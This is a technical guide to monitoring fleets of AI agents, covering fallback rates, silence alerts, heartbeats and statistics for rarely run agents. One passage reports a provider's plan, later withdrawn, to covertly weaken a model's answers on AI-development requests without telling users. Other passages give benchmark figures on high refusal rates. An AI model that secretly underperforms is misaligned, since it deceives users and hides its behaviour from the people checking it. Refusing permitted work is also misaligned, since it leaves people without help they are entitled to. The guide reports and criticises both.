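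The 85% reduction is an average and might not help this company much. The August update mainly allowed everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results, and more clinical work. Fable 5 still fell back to Opus 5 on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so if the five agents design molecules, their rate could stay close to 60%.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from several independent testing organisations that show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back for roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

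Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it declined and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The overall index alone therefore doesn't show how much refusals can affect a single benchmark. The drop on GPQA Diamond comes entirely from declined questions that Opus had answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have declined at least 37% of the set.

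### When zero is a fault

A fallback rate of zero can be a warning sign for a busy agent, even though it looks like perfect service. If the support agent normally falls back on 2% of its 357 daily runs, the chance of a day without a fallback is less than one in 1,000. The invoice agent, with the same rate but only five runs a day, would have no fallbacks on nine days in ten.

If a busy agent's fallback rate drops to zero, the fallback path may be broken. A software update may have removed the fallback setting, in which case refusals rise at the same time, or the password for the backup provider may have expired. The path may also work while the measurement fails. To check both, an engineer can regularly block the main provider for a test account, confirm that the backup answers, and then look for that fallback on the dashboard.

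A third possibility is that the provider weakens its model's answers without switching models. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original wording from Fable 5's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model internally. It would not tell the user, and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Every method of counting fallbacks would have given zero for these requests, because there was no refusal or substitute model to count.

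According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected these interventions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received weakened answers. Organisations that develop language models probably send more than average, so the affected share of their requests would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

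Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. The next day Anthropic told her, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a longer statement from the company's developer account. In it, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It chose invisible ones so it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false positives.

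Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the reversal in its list of changes for 11 June. Requests that trigger this safeguard now fall back to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity requests do. A customer that builds language models would have measured a higher fallback rate that week, even if the answers were no worse.

### Growth that no alert catches

Many alerts are designed to detect spikes. A typical rule sends a message if the fallback rate doubles within a week. Suppose the support agent's rate starts at 2% and grows by a tenth of its value each week, perhaps because more customers discover that they can ask for a person. With 2,500 runs a week, the first increase is from 50 fallbacks to 55, well within chance variation. After 26 weeks the rate has reached 24% without triggering the alert.

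Comparing each week with the week four weeks earlier doesn't help either, because the rate grows by only 46% in that time. As with bad answers, the operator needs a fixed reference, such as the agent's rate in the month after its owner last approved it. The cumulative-sum test also works if its allowance stays fixed.

### An objective for work served as intended

The owner can turn these counts into a service-level indicator:

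share served as intended = runs served entirely in the intended way ÷ all runs that needed serving

The owner first has to write down which routes are intended. The invoice agent may schedule payments only up to €5,000, so passing a larger invoice to a clerk is an intended route, but passing a €40 invoice to a clerk because the model was unavailable is a fallback.

Runs that got no answer belong in the denominator. Suppose 600 of the support agent's 10,000 runs ended in a fallback and another 100 got no answer. The share of runs served as intended is 9,300 ÷ 10,000, or 93%. Leaving out the 100 unanswered runs would raise it to 93.9%, and the agent would look better if the fallback path failed completely.

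The owner can set a first target as for any other objective, but a single target for the whole fleet won't work. The drug company's five biology agents serve at most 40% of their runs as intended, so they would miss a 95% target every month. If the objective were low enough for them to meet, their burn rate could never reach the usual paging thresholds. A fixed limit on each kind of fallback is more useful for these agents.

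The company could also apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations less restrictive biology safeguards. Or it could make Opus 5 the intended model for the five agents. That could immediately bring their share served as intended close to 100%, but the answers would be no better, and some might be worse because Opus 5 would be writing answers that Fable 5 used to write. The chart should mark the date of such a change so that nobody mistakes it for a repair.

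A run can be bad even when it is served as intended, or good when a substitute handles it, so this objective doesn't replace the one for good runs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The gap doesn't measure the effect of switching, because the two groups contained different tasks and the second may have been harder. To measure that effect for its own agents, a company can use a test account to send the substitute copies of requests that Fable 5 answered, then have people grade both answers without knowing which model wrote them. The result applies only to requests that Fable 5 answers, but it gives the owner some basis for deciding how many fallbacks to tolerate.

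## Alerting when an agent stops reporting

Failure rates, quality scores and fallback rates only cover runs that leave a record. If the invoice agent stops running, it produces no failures, poor answers or fallbacks. A rule such as "alert if more than 5% of runs failed in the past hour" then has no runs to evaluate, so no alert fires even though suppliers are not being paid.

Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, collects numbers from programs at regular intervals and stores them as time series, each a sequence of values with labels such as the agent's name. An alert rule is a query, and Prometheus raises an alert for every series that the query returns. If the agent's series has disappeared, the query returns nothing and nobody gets a message. Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) warns that a misspelt metric name gives the same empty result as a healthy system,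 without an error. By default, a simple query also reuses a series' last value for up to five minutes, so after an agent stops reporting, its numbers still look normal until they vanish.

### A recorded zero and a missing series

An alert on the failure share does not distinguish between a recorded count of zero runs and a missing series. A recorded zero means that the instrumentation was working, while a missing series means only that the store received nothing.

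| The past hour | Runs | Failed runs | Failure share | Alert at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 runs, all good | 20 | 0 | 0% | No |
| No invoices arrived | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | No |
| The agent crashed | Missing | Missing | No result | No |
| 20 runs, all bad | 20 | 20 | 100% | Yes |

Prometheus returns 0 ÷ 0 as NaN ("not a number"), which doesn't count as greater than 5%. Response times have the same problem. According to Prometheus' *Query functions*, a percentile calculated from zero observations is also NaN.

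To distinguish the two cases, Prometheus' *Instrumentation* advises developers to export a zero for every series they know may exist. Most Prometheus client libraries do this automatically, but only for metrics without labels. A counter labelled with an agent's name therefore needs a line of code that sets it to zero when the agent starts.

An operator can also supply the zero in the query. Julius (2023), in *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus*, does this by multiplying a metric called `up` by 0. Prometheus creates `up` for every program it tries to collect from and sets it to 1 if the collection worked and 0 if it failed. The product is 0 either way, so the operator needs a second alert on `up` itself to catch failed collections. A cruder method is to return 0 whenever the query finds nothing, but that would make a dead invoice agent look idle on its chart. Grafana, a maker of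 dashboard and alerting software, suggests this method only where missing data is harmless.

CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, lets the operator choose how an alarm treats missing data. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* defines four settings, and AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends uses for them.

| Setting | Alarm state if all recent data are missing | Suitable for |
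| --- | --- | --- |
| `missing` (default) | Insufficient data | Metrics that should always report |
| `notBreaching` | OK | Error counts that report only when an error occurs |
| `breaching` | Alarm | Heartbeats |
| `ignore` | Unchanged | Alarms that should keep their last state through a gap |

The `breaching` setting seems to suit agents, except when one CloudWatch alarm covers many series, such as one for each agent. If a single series disappears from such an alarm, its state changes to OK whatever the setting. The setting applies only if all the series disappear.

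Grafana's alerts behave similarly. Suppose the invoice agent fails on every run in the morning, which sets off an alert, and then crashes at noon. After two evaluation intervals without data, Grafana switches the alert to "Normal" and sends the engineer a message that the problem is resolved. Grafana attaches the reason, `MissingSeries`, to the alert, but the message shows it only if the team has set that up. Grafana chose this behaviour because cloud servers are started and shut down all day, but it suits agents less well, because an agent should disappear only when somebody retires it.

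Reliability objectives can go wrong in the same way. Datadog's *Time Slice SLOs* describes an objective that divides time into slices of one or five minutes and counts every slice without data as good. If an agent meets its condition in 90% of slices for 14 days and is then dead for 14 days, its result for the 28 days is 95%, higher than if it had kept running at 90%. Datadog's objectives based on event counts ignore missing data, according to *SLO Type Comparison*, which would leave the figure at 90%. A third type takes its data from an existing alert. Datadog's *Monitor-based SLOs* lists the alert setting "Show NO DATA" as uptime and "Show NO DATA and notify" as downtime, so choosing whether to be notified about missing data also changes the reliability figure.

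Other vendors let operators count silence as failure. Sumo Logic's *Improved Data Handling for Window and Threshold-Based SLOs (Observability)* (2024) announced that its software would treat empty windows as zero instead of as successful. An empty window then fails a condition such as "at least one heartbeat" but still passes "fewer than five errors". OpenObserve separates time slices it never measured from slices where the query succeeded but found nothing, and operators can have it count the second kind as bad.

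### Finding missing agents across a fleet

The Prometheus function `absent()` returns 1 when no series matches a description. Robust Perception, a Prometheus consultancy, notes that Prometheus has no way to determine which series should exist, so somebody has to write a separate rule for each job. For 1,000 agents, that means 1,000 rules. The *Absent Metrics Operator*, an open-source tool, generates these rules from a company's existing alert rules, but it generates none for an agent that has no alert rule.

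Grafana's documentation gives a shorter alternative, a single query that finds every series that reported in the past 24 hours but not in the past 10 minutes. It has three weaknesses for agents. An agent whose process exists only during a run would trigger the alert several times a day. The alert disappears after 24 hours, because the agent's last report then falls outside the query's window, so a failure on Friday night leaves no alert on Monday. An agent that has never reported doesn't trigger the alert.

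The inventory solves most of this problem. A small program can export one series for each listed agent, including its expected activity, and a single rule can then find every listed agent that has not reported for too long. The alert stays on until someone repairs the agent or changes its inventory entry.

### What each signal proves

Counting runs is one way to notice a silent agent. An agent can also send signals on purpose, and some prove more than others.

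| Signal | What it proves | A fault that it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process heartbeat, sent by a separate thread | The process is running | The agent has hung in the middle of a tool call |
| Heartbeat from inside the work loop | The loop is still turning | The mailbox password has expired, so every pass finds no mail |
| Signal after verified completion | The agent finished a piece of work | Anything that has broken since then |
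| Synthetic task | The agent can still do this kind of task | Real work arrives by a route that the test skips |

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin et al., 2026) proposes a common format for the two kinds of heartbeat. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds, and a separate server marks the agent `unreachable` if a heartbeat does not arrive. The paper recommends sending the heartbeat from the main work loop, with a counter that the agent increases whenever it makes progress. If heartbeats keep arriving but the counter stops increasing, the server can mark the agent `stalled`. The protocol is a first draft, and no standards body has reviewed it.

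A work-loop heartbeat needs a long timeout. If the loop waits eight minutes for a model call, the agent sends nothing during that time, and a one-minute timeout will cause a false alarm on every such call. An agent can also wait a long time for a person's approval. Gosmar and colleagues give tasks awaiting approval their own state, so that an operator can distinguish a delayed approval from a hung agent.

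For agents that have no process between runs, Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the hosting platform or the program that starts the agent report on its behalf. Such a heartbeat shows that the platform is up, but the agent may still fail when it starts.

A system outside the agent has to detect when the agent's heartbeat stops. Sadler, Graham and Worley (2026), in *Big Brains, Tiny Board*, learned this while building a camera system that photographs fruit flies every ten minutes and is maintained by a coding agent. During development, someone stopped a video service for unrelated work, which also stopped the photographs. Nothing restarted them, and the team lost 51 hours of data before anyone noticed. The team then moved the photography into its own service, which restarts after a crash, and had the device check in regularly with an external service that messages the researcher's phone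 if the check-ins stop. In a later 26-day run, the agent was logged out for 11 days and the camera kept working. This shows the value of keeping essential work independent of the agent, but Sadler and colleagues don't report any failure that the external service detected.

Their paper also uses "heartbeat" for a daily prompt that tells the agent to check the disk, the network and the newest photograph. A logged-out agent can't run that check, so the prompt can't replace a heartbeat that someone else monitors.

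For batch jobs, the Prometheus documentation lists the time of the last success as the most important metric. It advises programs to export the time itself, such as 14:05, rather than the minutes elapsed since then. If an agent exports "3 minutes since the last success" and then hangs, the figure may stay at 3 for days. When the agent exports a fixed time, the monitoring system calculates the age, which keeps growing after the agent stops. The invoice agent should update the time only after the payment system confirms the payment. Otherwise, an agent that exits early on every run will appear to be succeeding.

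A synthetic task is the most informative of these signals because it can produce evidence when there is no real work. Every four hours, a program could email an invoice from a test supplier to the agent's usual mailbox and look for the scheduled test payment. If that normally takes ten minutes, the program can detect a complete breakdown, such as an expired mailbox password, within about four hours and ten minutes. One test a day for each of the company's 960 less busy agents would add 960 runs to its 50,000, or about 2%. The tests need a label that excludes them from the count of real runs. Otherwise, an agent that still handles its tests but no longer receives real invoices will never look quiet.

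### An alert that is always on

These signals are useless if the alarm system has failed. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, part of a Prometheus training course, describes a continuous test of it. The operator writes a rule that is always true, such as `vector(1)`, so its alert never stops firing. Alertmanager, the program that sends out Prometheus' alerts, forwards it every few minutes to a service outside the company. If the alert doesn't arrive on time, that service contacts the engineer on duty. A crashed Prometheus server, an expired password or a broken internet connection would each stop the alert from arriving. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends testing the whole path over setting separate alerts on each part.

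The always-on alert's rule, `vector(1)`, uses no data from agents, so the alert keeps firing even if Prometheus has stopped collecting from all of them. A better version for a fleet fires only while Prometheus is receiving fresh records from a small test agent, so it also tests the collector. Either version reaches the outside service by its own route, so it can't show that a page about the invoice agent would reach the right person. The outside service also needs occasional testing, since monitors can fail unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) records a watchdog that was down for seven days.

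### How long a silence is too long

A threshold for silence depends on how often the agent normally runs. Suppose that runs arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per hour. Divide a period of t hours into n very short intervals. Each contains a run with probability λt/n, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches:

probability of a gap longer than t = e^(−λt)

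The operator chooses α, the share of normal gaps that may cause a false alarm, sets the probability equal to α and solves for t:

silence threshold t = ln(1/α) ÷ λ

At α = 0.001, ln(1/α) is about 6.9, so the threshold is always 6.9 times the average gap between runs.

| Agent | Average rate | Threshold at α = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | 357 a day | 28 minutes |
| Mail-sorting agent | 2 an hour | 3.5 hours |
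| Invoice agent | 5 a day | 33 hours |
| Contract-review agent | 1 a week | 7 weeks |

The threshold works well for the support agent and hardly at all for the contract-review agent. An agent that rare needs other methods.

An α of 0.001 sounds strict, but it applies to every gap, and an agent has about as many gaps as runs. For a whole fleet:

false alarms per day = number of agents × runs per agent per day × α

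If 1,000 agents make 10 runs a day each, an α of 0.001 gives 1,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a day. If one agent dies each day, ten of every eleven alarms are false, and engineers will soon stop looking at them. A smaller α reduces the false alarms but delays the real ones.

| α | Threshold at 10 runs a day | False alarms from 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 hours | 100 a day |
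| 0.001 | 17 hours | 10 a day |
| 0.0001 | 22 hours | 1 a day |
| 0.00001 | 28 hours | 1 every 10 days |

For these agents, each tenfold reduction in false alarms delays the alarm by another 5.5 hours. Whatever its usual run rate, an agent that stops misses about six runs on average before the alarm at α = 0.001, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 more.

One α for the whole fleet is a poor choice when some agents are much busier than others. At α = 0.001, the company with 50,000 runs a day would get 50 false alarms a day, 45 of them from its 40 busy agents. Those agents average 1,125 runs a day each, so lowering their α to one in a million raises their threshold only from 9 minutes to 18 and cuts their false alarms to about one every three weeks. For the other 960 agents, an α of 0.0001 gives one false alarm every two days between them and a threshold of about 42 hours.

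### Nights, holidays and bursts

The formula assumes that a run is equally likely at any hour, which is wrong for most office work. Take an agent that runs only on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., averaging one run an hour. Its 10 runs a day give a threshold of about 16.6 hours, and the office is closed for 14 hours each night. The agent therefore triggers a false alarm if it is also idle for a total of 2.6 hours at the end of one day and the start of the next, which happens on about 27% of weeknights. A fleet of 1,000 such agents would produce about 270 false alarms each weeknight, and every agent would trigger one each weekend.

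The operator can fix this by measuring silence in expected runs instead of hours. This means estimating the expected number of runs for each hour of the week, adding up these numbers since the last run and raising the alarm when the total reaches 6.9. For the office agent, that takes 6.9 working hours. If its last run was at 4 p.m. on Friday, two hours count on Friday and the alarm goes off just before 1 p.m. on Monday. The operator has to take holidays from a calendar, because estimates based on previous weeks would predict normal traffic on 25 December.

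Bursts are harder to correct for. Suppose a purchasing system sends the invoice agent batches of ten invoices at random times, averaging one batch a day. The average is again 10 runs a day, but half of normal gaps between batches exceed the 17-hour threshold. Treating each batch as one event raises the threshold to 6.9 days, so the agent could be down for almost a week before the alert fires. The operator could instead base the threshold on the longest gaps in the agent's own history, but estimating the gap length that only one in 1,000 exceeds takes well over 1,000 recorded gaps.

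Data on serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, show how far the assumption of random arrivals holds for other automated work. *SPES* (2024) tested records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that 45% of functions triggered by web requests fitted random arrivals, with 36% excluded because they had too few calls. It also found that some rarely used functions are called in clusters. *Practical Scheduling for Real-World Serverless Computing* (2021) reports that 0.6% of Azure functions received 90% of the calls, and traffic may be just as uneven across agents. In *How Does It Function?* (2023), about 70% of functions on one of Huawei's public platforms ran at most once every 12 hours. Even if those runs arrived at random, the alert threshold at α = 0.001 would be at least three and a half days of silence. The exact shares may not carry over to agents, but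 a company should expect alerts based on silence alone to be slow for much of its fleet.

Where the operator can see work waiting, the age of the oldest unprocessed item is a much better signal. For systems that process data in the background, Prometheus similarly recommends paging someone when data takes too long to get through. If the invoice agent normally opens each email within ten minutes, an alert on any invoice that has waited an hour would catch a failure far sooner than the 33-hour threshold, and it wouldn't fire on holidays when no invoices arrive. The program that checks the mailbox needs its own login so that the check still works if the agent's password expires.

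### Deadlines for scheduled agents

An agent that runs on a timer needs a deadline, because the gaps between its runs aren't random. The nightly report agent runs once a day, so the formula would allow 6.9 days of silence before an alert, although the agent's owner would notice the missing report the same morning. If the report is due at 7 a.m. and takes 20 minutes to produce, an alert at 6 a.m. leaves time to run the agent by hand.

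For jobs that repeat often, Prometheus recommends allowing enough time for at least two full runs before alerting. A job that starts every four hours and takes one hour gets a deadline 10 hours after its last success. A single failure then needs no human attention, and if the company can't tolerate one, Prometheus suggests running the job more often. That advice doesn't help with the tax agent, since waiting for two quarterly runs would take half a year. Its deadlines should come from the filing date, with one alert if no run has started by 6 a.m. on 10 July and another if the tax office hasn't confirmed the filing by noon.

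Timers aren't always regular. *Priority-Aware Scheduler for Serverless Functions Provision and Load Balancing* (2026) found that 68% of timer-triggered Azure functions ran at regular or nearly regular intervals. *Serverless in the Wild* (2020) mentions one reason for irregular gaps, which is that an application can have several timers. An agent with a nightly job and a monthly one needs a deadline for each, because a successful nightly run would otherwise hide a missed monthly one.

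### Finding out why an agent is quiet

A silence alert can have five explanations: nobody currently needs the agent, its trigger is broken, the agent is down, its measurements are getting lost, or somebody has retired it. An engineer can usually tell these apart with four checks, shown below for the invoice agent.

1. Look for actions in systems outside the agent's own records. New payments under its credentials mean that only its measurements are getting lost, probably at the collector if dozens of agents went quiet in the same minute. This check comes first because an unobserved agent that can spend money is the most dangerous of the five cases.
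2. Look up the agent in the inventory. If its owner retired or paused it, the engineer closes the alert. If the first check found payments dated after the retirement, the agent still has access that someone should have removed.
3. Look for waiting work. If invoices are piling up, go to the fourth check. An empty mailbox suggests that there is no demand, but mail forwarding may have failed, so the engineer emails a test invoice from outside the company. If the agent processes it, there was probably nothing to do. If it never reaches the mailbox, the fault lies before the agent. If it arrives and stays unread, go to the fourth check.
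4. Start a run by hand with a synthetic task. If it succeeds, the agent works and its trigger is broken. If it fails, the agent or something it depends on is dead, and the trace or error message should show which.

The same order works for a scheduled agent, except that the third check is whether a run was due. For an agent with no outside records, such as one that only reads documents and answers questions, the first check can use the model gateway's log. If that log is empty too, the provider's bill may still show calls that bypassed the gateway.

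Restarting the agent before the checks often gets it working again but destroys the evidence of what went wrong. It can also cause new damage. If the invoice agent has been down for three days, a clerk may have paid the urgent invoices by hand, and the restarted agent will find the same invoices unread and pay them again. Someone should review the backlog before the agent processes it.

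## Judging agents that run only rarely

An agent that reports on time may still work badly, and most of the company's agents run too rarely for anyone to estimate their individual failure rates quickly. The 960 less busy agents average about five runs a day each, the contract-review agent runs once a week, and the tax agent runs four times a year.

Agents that run rarely can be listed in the inventory and still go unwatched. A dashboard that ranks agents by volume puts the invoice agent below the 40 busy ones, probably off the first screen. If reviewers draw 50 runs a day at random from the fleet's 50,000, about 45 come from the busy agents, and one of the invoice agent's runs turns up about every 200 days. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns of the same problem when a company tests a change on a small share of traffic, because a sample spread over many agents can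 be too small to show that one of them has got worse.

Percentage alerts, by contrast, fire too often. If an agent runs five times a day, one bad run is a 20% failure rate, and an agent that does 95% of its runs well has at least one bad run on 23% of days. An alert at 20% would therefore fire about 217 times a day across 960 healthy agents. The team will probably add a condition such as "only if the agent made at least 20 runs today", which stops the false alarms by switching off the alert for nearly all of these agents.

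Google gives a similar example from web services. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives 10 requests an hour, one failure raises that hour's failure rate to 10% and uses 13.9% of the 30-day error budget. (Google puts the burn rate at 1,000, but 10% ÷ 0.1% is 100, which is still high enough to page someone.) Coralogix, a monitoring vendor, says low traffic is the most common cause of misleading objectives. *Agent Fleet Observability*, from tianpan.co, recommends splitting the fleet's error rate by prompt, model and tool. That helps with busy agents, but each split leaves fewer runs in each group.

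### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its runs, independently each time. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 clean runs, an agent's failure rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that an agent meets a 95% objective takes 59 clean runs, which is more than a year for the contract-review agent. Showing that it meets a 99% objective takes 299, or nearly six years.

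Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. If only six of the invoice agent's 30 clean runs involved foreign currency, the agent could be failing on up to 39% of such invoices. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the upper bound after 30 clean runs is about 14%.

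The margin of error that most software prints is wrong for small samples. It is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. After 30 clean runs the margin is zero, which would imply that the agent never fails. After nine good runs out of ten, the formula gives a range from 71% to 109%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or one based on the Beta distribution, which both stay between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for the 30 clean runs and from 60% to 98% for the nine in ten.

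Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the interval is less reliable near either end. If an agent's true rate is 95%, the interval contains it only about 88% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that came in related groups. In small samples, even the standard correction for groups gave intervals that were too narrow. Thirty invoices from three suppliers are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than thirty from thirty suppliers.

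### How many runs reveal a decline

Suppose the objective is 95% and the agent has fallen to 90%. The company wants an 80% chance of noticing, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of graded runs it needs is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

At 10 graded runs a week, that takes 15 weeks. Large declines need far fewer runs.

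| Share of good runs falls from 95% to | Graded runs needed | Time at 10 a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | About 150 | 15 weeks |
| 80% | 27 | Under 3 weeks |
| 50% | 5 | Half a week |

These figures compare the agent with a fixed objective. Comparing it with its own past takes about 340 graded runs from before the fall to 90% and 340 from after it, because the earlier rate is uncertain too. Grading mistakes raise all of these numbers. For a low-traffic agent, monitoring can realistically detect collapses, but it can't detect small declines quickly.

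*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how much data a finer test can require. Its test compares each agent's recent behaviour with a reference and sets stricter limits for riskier agents. On a simulated inventory, the test passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven whose behaviour the experiment had altered. But it used 100 runs per agent, which would take the contract-review agent almost two years. The altered agents were also easy to spot because they exceeded their limits by a factor of 3.3 to 8.3.

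### Borrowing evidence from similar agents

An agent with ten runs has little history, but 50 similar agents may have plenty. A beta-binomial model uses their results as a starting point, which it describes with a Beta distribution. Beta(19, 1) counts as much as 20 earlier runs, of which 19 were good and one was bad. The agent's own runs are then added:

estimated success rate = (19 + good runs) ÷ (20 + all runs)

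If 3 of the agent's 10 runs were bad, the estimate is 26 ÷ 30, or 86.7%. If 30 of 100 were bad, it is 89 ÷ 120, or 74.2%. The raw success rate is 70% in both cases, but the agent's own runs get a third of the weight in the first estimate and five sixths in the second.

The number of borrowed runs should reflect how much the agents differ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Beta distribution by its mean and its strength, which is the number of borrowed runs, and estimates both from data. In this example, the mean is 95% and the strength is 20, so the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the strength would be about 118, and 3 bad runs in 10 would lower the estimate only to 93%.

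Besides the estimate of 86.7%, the model gives the probability that the agent is missing its objective. Before its ten runs, the agent had a 38% chance of being below 95% and a 14% chance of being below 90%. After the ten runs, three of which were bad, those chances are 95% and 67%. The company should set its alert on the probability of missing the objective, because the estimate alone makes three bad runs look less serious than they are.

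### When pooling hides a bad agent

Hospital statisticians have argued about this kind of pooling for years, because they too must judge many units with few cases each. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) re-analysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts. The pattern fitted the statistical rule that small units vary more by chance, and so tend to fill both ends of a league table. Agents with few runs would do the same. If 960 agents with a true success rate of 95% each make ten runs, about 575 will have a perfect record and about 83 will have two or more bad runs.

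Pooling removes many of these false extremes, but also some real ones. In *Quality of Quality Measurement*, Glance, Li and Dick (2016) simulated hospitals with 200 cases each, including bad ones with twice the average rate of deaths or major complications.

| | With pooling | Without pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad hospitals that the method missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Flagged hospitals that were really average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

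Glance and colleagues prefer pooling if wrongly accusing an average hospital does more harm than missing a bad one. For agents, missing a fault is usually worse. Somebody spends half an hour reading transcripts after a false flag, but a missed fault in the invoice agent could cost the company a significant amount of money.

*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a report by statisticians for CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, supports that distinction. It says that most parties want some pooling in published figures, but that internal quality control may not need it. It also cites unpublished research in which separate estimates for each hospital were substantially better at finding outliers. A company could therefore use pooled estimates to rank its agents and each agent's own record to decide which ones to examine more closely.

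The group whose average an agent's estimate is pulled towards can matter as much as the agent's own runs. Medicare's model pulls hospitals' estimated death rates towards the national average, although hospitals with few patients tend to have higher death rates. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) found that Medicare's method of estimation and adjustment removed nearly all differences between low-volume hospitals. CMS describes considerable debate over whether to pull small hospitals' estimates towards the average of similar hospitals instead.

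Rarely used agents may also be worse than busy ones, since fewer people have found and corrected their faults. If their success rate averages 80%, Beta(16, 4) is the right starting point, and an agent with ten clean runs gets an estimate of 86.7%. Starting from the fleet's Beta(19, 1) would give 96.7%.

The comparison group should contain agents that do the same kind of work with the same model and tools, on inputs of similar difficulty and with similar traffic. The company should choose the group before looking at the results and leave the agent being judged out of the group's average. It should also compare the whole group with a fixed reference, because if the shared model gets worse, all the agents decline together and each still looks normal beside the others.

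### False alarms from 1,000 tests

A statistical test usually produces a p-value, the probability that a healthy agent would do at least as badly as the one tested by chance. If the company flags every agent with a p-value below 5%, 1,000 healthy agents will produce about 50 false alarms a day. If ten other agents are broken and the test catches eight of them, only about one alarm in seven is real.

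The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 1,000 agents, the limit becomes 0.005%, and an agent with ten reviewed runs is flagged only if at least six were bad. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of healthy agents among those flagged.

The company sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the agent at rank k a limit of 5% × k ÷ number of agents. It finds the last agent whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that agent and every agent before it. The p-values in this list of eight agents are based on a healthy agent having 95% good runs.

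| Rank | Agent | Bad runs | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 4 of 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00625 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 3 of 10 | 0.0115 | 0.01250 | Yes |
| 3 | C | 3 of 12 | 0.0196 | 0.01875 | Yes |
| 4 | D | 2 of 5 | 0.0226 | 0.02500 | Yes |
| 5 | E | 3 of 15 | 0.0362 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | F | 2 of 20 | 0.264 | 0.03750 | No |
| 7 | G | 1 of 10 | 0.401 | 0.04375 | No |
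| 8 | H | 0 of 30 | 1.000 | 0.05000 | No |

Agent C is slightly over its own limit, but the procedure flags it because agent D, further down, is within its limit. Without a correction, the company would also flag agent E. With the Bonferroni correction, it would flag only agent A.

The same procedure becomes more sensitive when many agents are performing badly. In a fleet of 1,000, it would not flag a single agent with 4 bad runs in 10 if all the others looked healthy, but if 21 agents had that record, it would flag all 21.

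### Looking again every day

The 5% limit applies to one list on one day. In *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) simulated running the procedure on successive batches of tests and found that the false discovery rate over all the batches could be much higher than the 5% set for each.

On a day when every agent is healthy, the procedure has up to a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm. At 5%, false alarms occur on about 18 days a year. If the fleet also has ten real faults a year and the company finds and repairs each on the first day, almost two thirds of its alarms are false.

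Zrnic and colleagues' version adjusts the limit for each new batch according to how many flags earlier batches produced. Its basic guarantee requires the results of healthy agents to be independent. A daily test of the past 28 days breaks this condition, because two consecutive tests share 27 days of runs. Results from agents that share a model may also be dependent.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if a monitoring system will eventually raise a false alarm in a healthy fleet, a company that waits for the first alarm can't rule out a report in which every flagged agent is healthy. Making the alarms rarer doesn't change this.

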